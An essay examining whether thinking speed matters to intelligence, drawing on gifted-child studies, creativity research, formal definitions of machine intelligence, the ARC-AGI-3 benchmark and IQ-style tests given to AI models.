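None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two of the boys he rejected did. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* describes both cases. Luis Alvarez was about ten when he took the test and scored too low. He won the physics prize in 1968 for his work with hydrogen bubble chambers, which make the tracks of subatomic particles visible. William Shockley, who also scored too low, shared the 1956 physics prize for research that led to the transistor.

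Their cases show that a child can miss the cut-off and still do work of the highest rank. They are much weaker evidence about whether a higher score improves the chances of doing such work.

### Differences within the top 1 percent

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in the early 1970s. He gave bright children under 13 the SAT, a college entrance test meant for 17-year-olds. The SAT had enough hard questions to separate these children, who would all have answered nearly everything correctly on a test for their own age.

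David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later took over the study. Their *Intellectual Precocity* (2021) divides more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 percent.

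Lubinski and Kell (2018), in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students with Intellectual Gifts*, report odds ratios between 2.3 and 5 for these outcomes. An odds ratio of 3 means that if 10 percent of the bottom quarter had a patent (odds of 1 to 9), then 25 percent of the top quarter had one (odds of 3 to 9).

High scores might have helped indirectly, by getting children into better schools. Lubinski and Kell recount that a reviewer raised this objection to one of their group's papers, so the researchers separated the 240 participants who had attended one of the 15 best American graduate schools from the 766 who had attended others. Within both groups, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 still had more scientific publications and patents. The school is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though parents' encouragement or the children's own interests could explain some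 of it.

Lubinski and Benbow also describe two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. One group came from SMPY and the other from a similar programme at Duke University.

| Achievement | US population | Duke group (259 people) | SMPY group (320 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Under 2% | 37% | 44% |
| At least one patent | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | Under 1% in science, under 1% in literature | 39% | 24% |

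These rates are far above the general population's. Almost everyone in both groups had an estimated IQ above 160, but most had no doctorate and at least 85 percent had no patent.

Participants with equally high scores also went into different fields. Lubinski and Benbow report on 563 people who had taken the SAT and tests of spatial ability, such as imagining how a shape looks when it turns. Those who later obtained patents had been better at spatial than at verbal reasoning, and the opposite was true of those who published in the humanities or social sciences. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of creative work people did, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18 percent. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* links the level of achievement in general to the level of ability, and the field of achievement to the pattern of abilities, which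 a single IQ score does not show.

### Why the two studies agree

SMPY's findings are about odds, and a very rare event can remain rare even when its odds are much better. Terman drew his sample from about 168,000 children. Of the 166,000 or so he left out, two became laureates, a rate of 1 in 83,000. If the children he chose were ten times as likely to win, each had a 1 in 8,300 chance, and he could have expected 0.18 laureates among 1,500 children. The probability of having none would have been 83 percent. If they were fifty times as likely to win, the probability of having none would still have been 40 percent.

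The two studies are also judged by different standards. Critics of Terman count Nobel Prizes, while SMPY's researchers count patents, articles and doctorates. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that participants from two SMPY groups had produced 85 books, 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents. That is an impressive amount of professional work, but very few articles or patents change a field.

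Terman's test may also have missed abilities that Alvarez and Shockley had. It relied heavily on language, and both men did experimental physics, where spatial ability probably helps a great deal. Nobody can now check whether they would have qualified under a different test.

Opportunity matters as well. In SMPY's first two groups, which Stanley's team found in the 1970s, 28 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women earned doctorates. The men's figure is almost the same as in Terman's study half a century earlier, but the women's is six times as high. Both studies chose girls with exceptional scores, so the rise must be due mainly to changes in what universities and employers allowed women to do.

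### Cox's IQs for historical figures

Many of the IQ scores quoted for dead geniuses go back to Catharine Cox, a doctoral student of Terman's. In *Genetic studies of genius*, Cox (1926) took the most eminent names from an existing list and estimated how they would have scored as children. In *Galton, Terman, Cox*, Simonton (2020) gives the total as 301 creators and leaders.

None of the people Cox studied had taken an IQ test, so she and her assistants searched biographies for signs of early development, such as the age at which a child first read or wrote verse, and compared these with what an average child does at each age. Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (2020) praises them for reading sources in several languages and calculating how reliable the ratings were.

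The scores are still unreliable. They depend on which records survived, and Cox's first estimate for both Copernicus and Michael Faraday was only 105 because little was known about their childhoods. She believed the true IQs were well above the ratings and devised a correction, so the higher figures partly reflect her assumption about the missing evidence. The raters also knew that these children had become famous, and biographers tend to collect stories of famous people's early brilliance.

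The philosopher John Stuart Mill received one of the highest estimates, 190. He began Greek at three, but his father taught him intensively. His score is a ratio IQ, so it reflects an early start rather than quick thinking, and it does not show how much of that start was due to the teaching.

Simonton and Song (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain*, found that among 282 of Cox's subjects, those with higher estimated IQs were also more eminent. But more eminent people tend to have fuller biographies, which could explain part of this link. Cox's list also leaves out equally precocious children who never became famous, so it cannot show how often early brilliance leads to genius.

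### IQ and creativity in ordinary samples

Karwowski and colleagues combined 117 correlations between IQ test scores and creative achievement from 30 studies with 21,748 participants. The average correlation was 0.16, which means IQ accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in achievement. The correlation was 0.19 for science, 0.09 for the arts and 0.06 for everyday creativity such as cooking and humour. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies found a correlation of 0.17.

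Correcting for imprecise measurements would raise the correlation to about 0.21. The participants were also only 27 years old on average, so many had not had time to achieve much. But Karwowski and colleagues cite a study of 1,594 people whose childhood scores on Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.05 with their creative achievements at age 52.

These figures do not contradict SMPY. Most of the studies used a questionnaire that adds up achievements in ten areas, including dance and cooking, and most people score close to zero on it. Karwowski and colleagues also excluded studies of gifted students and had no sample of people at the Big-C level. Their result shows that IQ weakly predicts creative achievement among ordinary adults, but it does not establish what separates a great physicist from a good one.

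### Whether IQ stops mattering above a threshold

Many psychologists have suggested that creativity requires a certain IQ, often put at 120, and that a higher IQ makes no further difference. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* traces the idea to J. P. Guilford, who suggested in 1967 that creativity and intelligence would correlate more strongly among people of low intelligence than among those of high intelligence.

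According to *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, the hypothesis grew out of a mistake. Researchers had called intelligence necessary but not sufficient for creativity, and others took this to mean that more intelligence stops helping above some level. That doesn't follow, as basketball shows. A player needs a certain height to have much chance as a professional, and most tall people never become professionals, but extra height can still help a player who is already tall enough.

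Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier researchers saw a threshold, above which extra ability made no difference, because their studies could not have detected a difference. To detect one, a study needs a test hard enough to separate the highest scorers, because if everyone above a certain ability gets full marks, extra ability will seem to make no difference. It also needs a large sample, measures of several rare kinds of achievement, and enough years between the test and the achievements.

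For doctorates, patents and publications, SMPY is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, since all its participants were well above that. But an extra point may be worth more to some people than to others. *A conditional threshold hypothesis* proposes that the effect of intelligence depends on other traits, including openness, which means being curious and receptive to new ideas. SMPY's results also cannot be extended to a score of 333, which is far above any score in the study.

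### A slow mathematician

All this evidence concerns scores, and a high scorer need not be quick. The French mathematician Laurent Schwartz, who won the Fields Medal in 1950, thought he was slow. *To understand deeply or to know quickly?* quotes his autobiography, in which he says that at school he feared people would find out that his intelligence was an illusion. They never did, he adds, and he was "still just as slow". By the end of eleventh grade he had concluded that intelligence lies in deeply understanding things and how they relate to each other. He thought quickness was helpful, like a good memory, but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for intellectual success.

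His best-known work shows what he might have meant by understanding. The slope, or derivative, of a function is undefined where the function jumps. Physicists nevertheless calculated with the derivative of a step from 0 to 1, an infinitely tall and narrow spike called the delta function. Schwartz started from a rule that holds for any smooth function *f* and any smooth "test function" φ that is zero outside a limited interval:

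∫ f′(x) φ(x) dx = −∫ f(x) φ′(x) dx

The right-hand side contains no derivative of *f*, so it makes sense even if *f* has a jump. Schwartz used it to define the derivative in such cases. If *f* is a step at zero, the right-hand side equals φ(0), so the derivative of the step is the rule "take the value of φ at zero". This gave the physicists' spike an exact meaning. (Sergei Sobolev had used a similar definition in the 1930s.) Under the old definition, no one could have calculated the slope at the jump, however fast they worked.

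If Schwartz was right about himself, his case alone refutes the claim that every great mathematician is quick. It cannot show that speed is unimportant on average, just as reaction time can be related to IQ across a population without predicting each person's IQ. It also cannot support the other half of his remark, that speed is not sufficient, because that would require an example of a quick person who failed.

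It is also unclear how slow Schwartz was. He was comparing himself with other pupils at a demanding Paris school, and he won the Concours Général, a prestigious national competition, in Latin, according to an American Mathematical Society article about him. He could observe only how long he took to answer, and a pupil who examines an idea from several sides may answer late without thinking slowly. By his account, the main idea of his theory came to him in one night in 1944, after years of work on related problems.

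### Simonton's theory of creative ideas

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's theory of how original ideas arise makes it possible to separate the contribution of speed from the rest. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) builds on a 1960 paper by Donald Campbell. In this theory, a creator produces many ideas "blindly", meaning without knowing beforehand which will work, then tests them and keeps the good ones. The ideas need not be random.

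Simonton gives a formula for how creative an idea is:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here *p* is how likely the idea was to come to mind initially, *u* is how useful it is, and *v* is how much the creator already knew about its usefulness. Each runs from 0 to 1. An unlikely and very useful idea that began as an informed hunch, with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, has a creativity of about 0.41. When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, *p*, *u* and *v* all equal 1, so the creativity is zero however quickly the answer comes.

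In this formula, an idea that occurs to someone immediately counts as unoriginal. Originality depends on the order in which a person's ideas arrive, so thinking slowly is no advantage. A mind running 10,000 times faster would have the same ideas in the same order, so each would be exactly as original for it as before.

Some evidence from the history of art and invention fits the theory. Simonton reports that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* include many ideas he abandoned and some earlier ones he went back to. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* adds that Thomas Edison obtained 1,093 patents, most of which led nowhere, and that the patent office rejected about a third of his applications.

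Simonton once claimed that a creator's successes are a constant share of all attempts, so someone with twice as many works has about twice as many masterpieces. He now says this rule does not test the theory, because a finished work contains many ideas that the creator has already selected. He still holds that having more ideas improves the chance of a good one.

Critics such as Liane Gabora have objected to comparing creativity with Darwinian evolution. As Gabora (2013) describes the theory, a creator changes an idea in many ways, selects the best versions and repeats the process. Simonton has since dropped the Darwinian label, which he says he added to Campbell's theory.

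A more serious difficulty is that the theory follows almost entirely from Simonton's definition of creativity. If an idea counts as creative only when its value comes as a surprise, its creator could not have known that value beforehand. Simonton acknowledges that this looks like a tautology, but he also makes a prediction that could fail. If highly creative people usually had their best ideas on the first try, the theory would be wrong about them.

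### Which steps speed would help

Speed would help most with producing ideas. Suppose a scientist has 100 ideas a day, and one idea in a million is a major discovery. The average wait for a discovery is then 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A mind working 10,000 times faster would wait an average of one day.

Better ideas would give the same gain. If a scientist knew enough to avoid all but one in 10,000 of the bad ideas, about one idea in 100 would be a discovery, and the wait at ordinary human speed would again be a day. Simonton gives a small example from the discovery of the structure of DNA. James Watson tried models of four ways its bases might pair up, without using Erwin Chargaff's rules for the proportions of the bases. Those rules would have made his search much less blind.

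A fast mind could also learn from its failures and so improve its ideas. Scientific American's *The Science of Genius* reports that geniuses often take less time than their colleagues to master a field, and greater speed would shorten that time further. But if a mind can never form the idea that a problem requires, each attempt has zero chance of success, and making 10,000 times as many attempts would not help. Deutsch and his critics disagree about whether human minds have such gaps.

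The scientist must also judge which ideas to keep. Simonton quotes the chemist Linus Pauling's advice to "have lots of ideas and throw away the bad ones". Suppose the scientist recognises every discovery but also mistakes 1 percent of the bad ideas for discoveries. There will be about 10,000 false discoveries for each real one. At 10,000 times the speed, the scientist will have one real discovery and about 10,000 false ones every day, and they will be just as hard to tell apart. The extra time allows more checking, but this helps only if the checks reveal something new.

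Some ideas can only be tested by physical experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten. Edison needed a durable filament for his electric lamp, and finding out whether one burns for 1,000 hours takes almost six weeks. An inventor can test many filaments side by side, but that takes more lamps and more electricity.

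## Definitions of machine intelligence, and whether time counts

Whether a faster machine is more intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Computer scientists have proposed definitions exact enough to show whether the same program would score higher on a processor twice as fast. The answer differs between definitions.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for people, animals and any kind of machine. IQ was unsuitable because it compares a person with a group, and nobody could say which machines should make up the group. Legg and Hutter collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

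To make this exact, they describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment, such as a chess game or a maze. In each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after everything that has happened so far.
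- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

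Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complicated one of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that collects 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complicated one scores about 0.113. A specialist that collects 0.1 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complicated one scores about 0.013. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter conclude that the chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence.

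The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A longer formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter consider betting on the simpler rule intelligent, and their weights favour agents that do so.

Some researchers disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that the sixteen or so simplest environments would carry about 95 percent of the weight, so a genius who was careless with trivial tasks would score badly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would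 drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality, starting from a model's average performance over a broad range of tasks.

Legg and Hutter's formula for machine intelligence has no term for how long an agent takes to choose an action, and the environment does not change until it has chosen. Running a program on a faster processor would not change its actions or its score, and neither would slowing it to a billion years per move. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, a calculation that no computer could carry out.

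Legg and Hutter deliberately left time out of their definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others had defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent already works under them, so the definition needn't mention them. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, they think it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

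The rat example is a good argument about brain size but a weaker one about time. If two students solved the same problems and one took ten times as long, many people would call the quicker one more intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, speed does count in one way, because an agent that learns from fewer turns collects more reward, however long each turn takes.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical estimate.

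### Counting steps or counting seconds

One way to let time count is to measure how many steps a program takes. Leonid Levin, whose universal search procedure came up earlier, also proposed a measure of complexity that does this. The ordinary complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Levin adds the logarithm of the program's running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps), for whichever program makes this sum smallest

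A 1,000-bit program that takes about a trillion steps (2⁴⁰) has a value of 1,040. A 1,015-bit program that takes about a million steps (2²⁰) has a value of 1,035, which is better because it is lower. Doubling the number of steps raises the value by 1, the same as adding one bit to the program, and multiplying the steps by 10,000 raises it by only about 13.

Levin's measure applies to the problem, not to the person or machine that solves it. Hernández-Orallo used it to grade letter series for an intelligence test, the C-test. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g, so the next letter is g. People's C-test results correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test.

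Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress that Levin's "time" means steps, not seconds, since the complexity of a text can't depend on which computer prints it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) applies the same idea to agents by adding a time limit to universal intelligence and recommending that the limit be measured in units such as processor instructions. A program could then score higher by switching to a better method, as in the travelling salesman example, but not by running on a faster chip.

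Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that a measure of machine intelligence should also include elapsed time. They question whether a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one with the same results. They also object that if time were ignored, an exhaustive search through all possibilities would count as a good design for an intelligent machine. But they accept that many hard problems seem to be beyond a dull agent even with infinite time.

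They therefore propose four tests, two that include physical time and two that don't. In each pair, one is an "anytime" test, which the examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate of the agent's intelligence. The estimate improves the longer the test runs, and the test adjusts its difficulty to suit the agent. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the designers balance each environment so that random behaviour earns zero on average.

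*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) explains why a longer test helps an agent. The agent can explore at first, even by moving at random, and then use what it has learned for the rest of the test. A faster agent gets the same advantage because it takes more actions per second.

Suppose one of three buttons always earns 1 point and the other two always earn −½. An agent tries both wrong buttons first and then keeps pressing the right one. At one press a second, it averages 0.7 points per press over ten seconds. At twice the speed it averages 0.85, and at 10,000 times the speed 0.99997. An agent that presses at random has an expected average of zero at any speed. If the examiner allows ten presses instead of ten seconds, the first agent averages 0.7 however fast it is. In the timed version, speed brings the first agent closer to the maximum score, but only because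 it can learn.

The team later gave a prototype to humans and to some standard learning programs. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes from the results that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. That failure does not settle whether seconds should count, since a test can go wrong in other ways. (A more recent AGI score, based on the CHC model of human abilities, treats speed as a separate ability with its own share of the marks.)

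### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to judging intelligence by skill alone. Anyone can buy a machine more skill with more training data or more built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = skill gained on new tasks ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

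His full formula also gives more credit for tasks that differ more from anything the system has met before. By this definition, AlphaGo's enormous number of training games lowers its score. A faster processor would finish the same training sooner, but the score would stay the same because the amount of experience would not change.

Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC Prize, a foundation he set up with Mike Knoop, has since released two successors. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls efficiency a fundamental part of measuring intelligence, whereas Legg and Hutter regard efficiency in computing as important but separate.

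### How ARC-AGI-3 counts efficiency

The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), came out in March 2026 and consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation considers only games that at least two of them complete at the first attempt.

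Data, time, computing and risk are all resources that a player could waste. ARC Prize decided to represent them all by one number, how many actions a player takes. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

"Human actions" is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. If that number is 10, an AI that also takes 10 actions scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 50 scores 4 percent. ARC Prize stops the attempt if the AI exceeds five times the human number. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score zero. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40 percent.

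*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the ARC-AGI-3 score ignores delays for reasoning, and nothing in a game moves until the player acts. ARC Prize made the games turn-based rather than real-time because it wanted to test reasoning, not reflexes. A program would therefore get the same score if it ran on a processor twice as fast, or if it thought for a year before each move. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows the cost of each run separately.

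The number of actions is a poor measure of how much an AI computes, because an AI can take fewer actions by computing more. The score also covers only part of Chollet's definition, since it counts experience inside the game but not the AI's prior knowledge. ARC Prize tries to control for that knowledge by keeping the test games secret and making them unlike the public ones.

When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of its ARC test, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, even though the prompt contained only numbers. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. A high score may reflect efficient learning, long practice on similar puzzles, or both.

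### One model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both with several settings for how much the model reasons:

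| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally raised the score, although the low setting scored worst, below no reasoning at all. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. How Astra kept track of earlier work mattered more than how much it reasoned about each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

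The Next Web also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol got its score with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's score and the 62.7 percent Astra got with the same harness. The adapter may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, however, since a person remembers what they were thinking one move earlier.

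On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs took less than a third as long as the other runs. They also used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which accounts for about a twofold speedup. Much of the speedup therefore came from avoiding repeated work.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This advantage seems unrelated to speed, but a defender of the speed view can answer that thinking time saves actions, and that people might also have needed fewer if they had planned each move for an hour. The human players had about ten minutes per game and were offered a bonus for finishing, not for saving actions, so the comparison can't show how well they would have done with more time.

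ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Hall's intelligence per operation

In an essay for the Foresight Institute, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall suggests a way to take speed out of measurements of intelligence. He divides IQ in the everyday sense, which includes speed, by the number of operations the machine performs per second, and calls the result ISPO, for "intelligence seconds per operation". If two programs both have an IQ of 120, but one needs a trillion operations per second and the other needs ten billion, the second has a hundred times the ISPO.

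Hall argues that ISPO must have an upper limit. If better programs could raise it without limit, a person running an AI program by hand, flipping cards, could eventually hold a conversation at normal speed, which Hall considers impossible. He is probably right, since even reading a question takes some minimum number of operations. But nobody knows how far today's programs, or human brains, are from the limit, so it gives no reason to think that running faster is the only way a machine could surpass us.

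Dividing IQ by operations per second is harder to defend, because it removes the effect of speed only if doubling the speed doubles the IQ. If the same program has an IQ of 100 on one processor and 110 on another that is twice as fast, its ISPO is 45 percent lower on the faster processor. Dividing IQ also treats it as an amount with a true zero, which it is not. Hall's idea works for comparing programs that reach the same score, but counting their operations would be enough for that.

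### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that could pass for a person in conversation without doing anything that looks like thinking. Its programmers have stored a table with a sensible reply to everything that anyone might type during a conversation of limited length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply next to it. Block concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because how the machine produces the behaviour also matters.

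If the table answers instantly, it has the shortest possible time to solution. Yet most people would say that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who had to think of every reply. This is an objection to equating intelligence with solving problems quickly.

Nobody could build such a table. Legg and Hutter cite an estimate that English text contains about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, plausible texts of 500 characters. If each text took up one atom, the table would fill a cube more than 10²⁴ light-years across, and a signal would take longer than the age of the universe to cross it. A real machine has to work out most of its answers from something much smaller. But Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle, and different definitions of intelligence treat such a table very differently.

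| Measure | Same program, processor twice as fast | Complete lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Same score | Very high |
| Anytime test with physical time | Usually higher | Very high |
| Chollet's definition | Same score | Very low, since it had all its skill from the start |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Same score | Very high |
| Hall's ISPO | Same only if IQ also doubles | Very high, if a look-up takes few operations |

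Legg and Hutter accept the result for their own measure. They don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a very large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. This is reasonable for judging what a machine can do, but finding out whether it thinks as humans do, as in the claim about IQ 333, requires examining how it works internally. Dowe has proposed a test that does this by also requiring the machine to store its knowledge in compressed form, which rules out the table.

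### The Chinese room

The man in John Searle's Chinese room (1980) carries out a real program, unlike Block's machine. His English rulebook tells him which Chinese symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system. The whole room, including the rulebook and his notes, might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a brain understands things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that the man would then be running a second mind whose thoughts he can't access, and the dispute remains unresolved.

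Legg and Hutter give a more practical answer. Understanding is relevant to their purpose only if it affects what the system can do, in which case their measure already includes it.

Hall estimates that Searle's Chinese room would run about a quadrillion times slower than the computer, so an answer that takes the computer one second would take the man in the room 32 million years. Neither Searle's argument nor the systems reply makes understanding depend on speed. Searle holds that a man who worked a quadrillion times faster would still not understand the symbols, while on the systems reply the room would understand Chinese, though very slowly.

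### Dennett's "Fast Thinking"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed, arguing in "Fast Thinking" (1987), a reply to Searle, that speed is essential to intelligence. An animal that needed an hour to recognise a predator would be dead before it did. Dennett thought that a system that cannot keep up with the events that matter to it is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. A Chinese room that took millions of years to answer a greeting would not be a competent speaker of Chinese.

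What matters for Dennett, as for the minds in Hutter's simulated society, is speed relative to the surroundings.

Universal intelligence can accommodate this argument if the environment does not wait for the agent. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy road. It receives a new observation every tenth of a second and stands still whenever it has not yet decided what to do. On a slow processor, it will often stand still at the wrong moment. Legg and Hutter's formula describes an agent only by its actions, so the same program on a faster processor counts as a different agent, and probably a better one. Speed is irrelevant to their measure only when the environment waits for the agent to act, as it does in ARC-AGI-3.

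The main reply to Dennett is that he has described what a mind needs to be useful or to survive, not what makes it intelligent. If a slow machine found a cure for a disease a century too late for the first patients, the cure would work just as well as if it had been found sooner, and finding it would have taken just as much understanding. Defenders of Dennett can say that this example works only because the disease still exists a century later.

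Even if Dennett is right, his argument makes speed necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Suppose a robot has one second to catch a ball, and its program needs two seconds to work out where the ball will land. A processor twice as fast lets it make the catch, and one 10,000 times as fast leaves it time to spare. But if the program calculates the path wrongly, the robot will miss however fast its processor is.

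The required speed also rises when the surroundings include faster minds. If machines that thought 10,000 times faster than people ran markets and fought wars, people might no longer keep up with the events that mattered to them. By Dennett's standard, people would then have become less intelligent, even though their brains had not changed.

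## IQ tests and human ability batteries applied to AI systems

None of the definitions computer scientists have proposed gives a machine an IQ score. Business leaders, journalists and websites still describe AI systems in IQ points, and some models have taken a test written for people. The published scores are as close as anyone has come to measuring a machine's IQ, and it is possible to check how much they depend on speed.

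### Forecasts in IQ points

In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted that a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within about thirty years. On the modern scale, that is 660 standard deviations above average. Under the bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^94,000 would score that high, so Son's figure can only mean that the chip would be enormously capable.

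Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI seemed to gain roughly one standard deviation of IQ a year, which was his impression rather than a measurement. One standard deviation is 15 points, so at a steady rate a machine would go from 100 to 333 in about fifteen and a half years.

Altman also wrote that year, in his essay "Three Observations", that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, including data and computing. On a logarithmic scale every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 1,000 units to 2,000 adds no more than going from one to two. A ten-thousandfold increase is only about thirteen doublings. If Altman is right, large increases in computing speed add comparatively little intelligence. But his rule requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of intelligence, and psychologists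 disagree about whether even IQ is such a scale.

### A Mensa test for language models

Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI gives AI models an online test from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the society for people who score in the top 2 percent on IQ tests. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker picks which of six shapes completes the pattern. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. IQ scores on the test run from 85 to 145.

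Mensa Norway says the result is only an indication and no substitute for a professional test. Mensa International offers the same puzzles "for entertainment purposes only" in its *Mensa IQ Challenge*, and warns that people often get different scores at different sittings.

When Lott showed the pictures to GPT-4, it sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the images, so he described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could in theory draw them. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports that GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, for an IQ of 85. Random guessing would get about six right. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's later model o1 got 25 right, a score that put it ahead of nine people in ten.

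If 13 right answers give an IQ of 85 and all 35 give 145, each extra puzzle solved adds about 2.7 points. A small difference between two models' scores is therefore a difference of one or two puzzles.

OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test in April 2025 (CryptoSlate, *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*). In Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first at 145. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 141.

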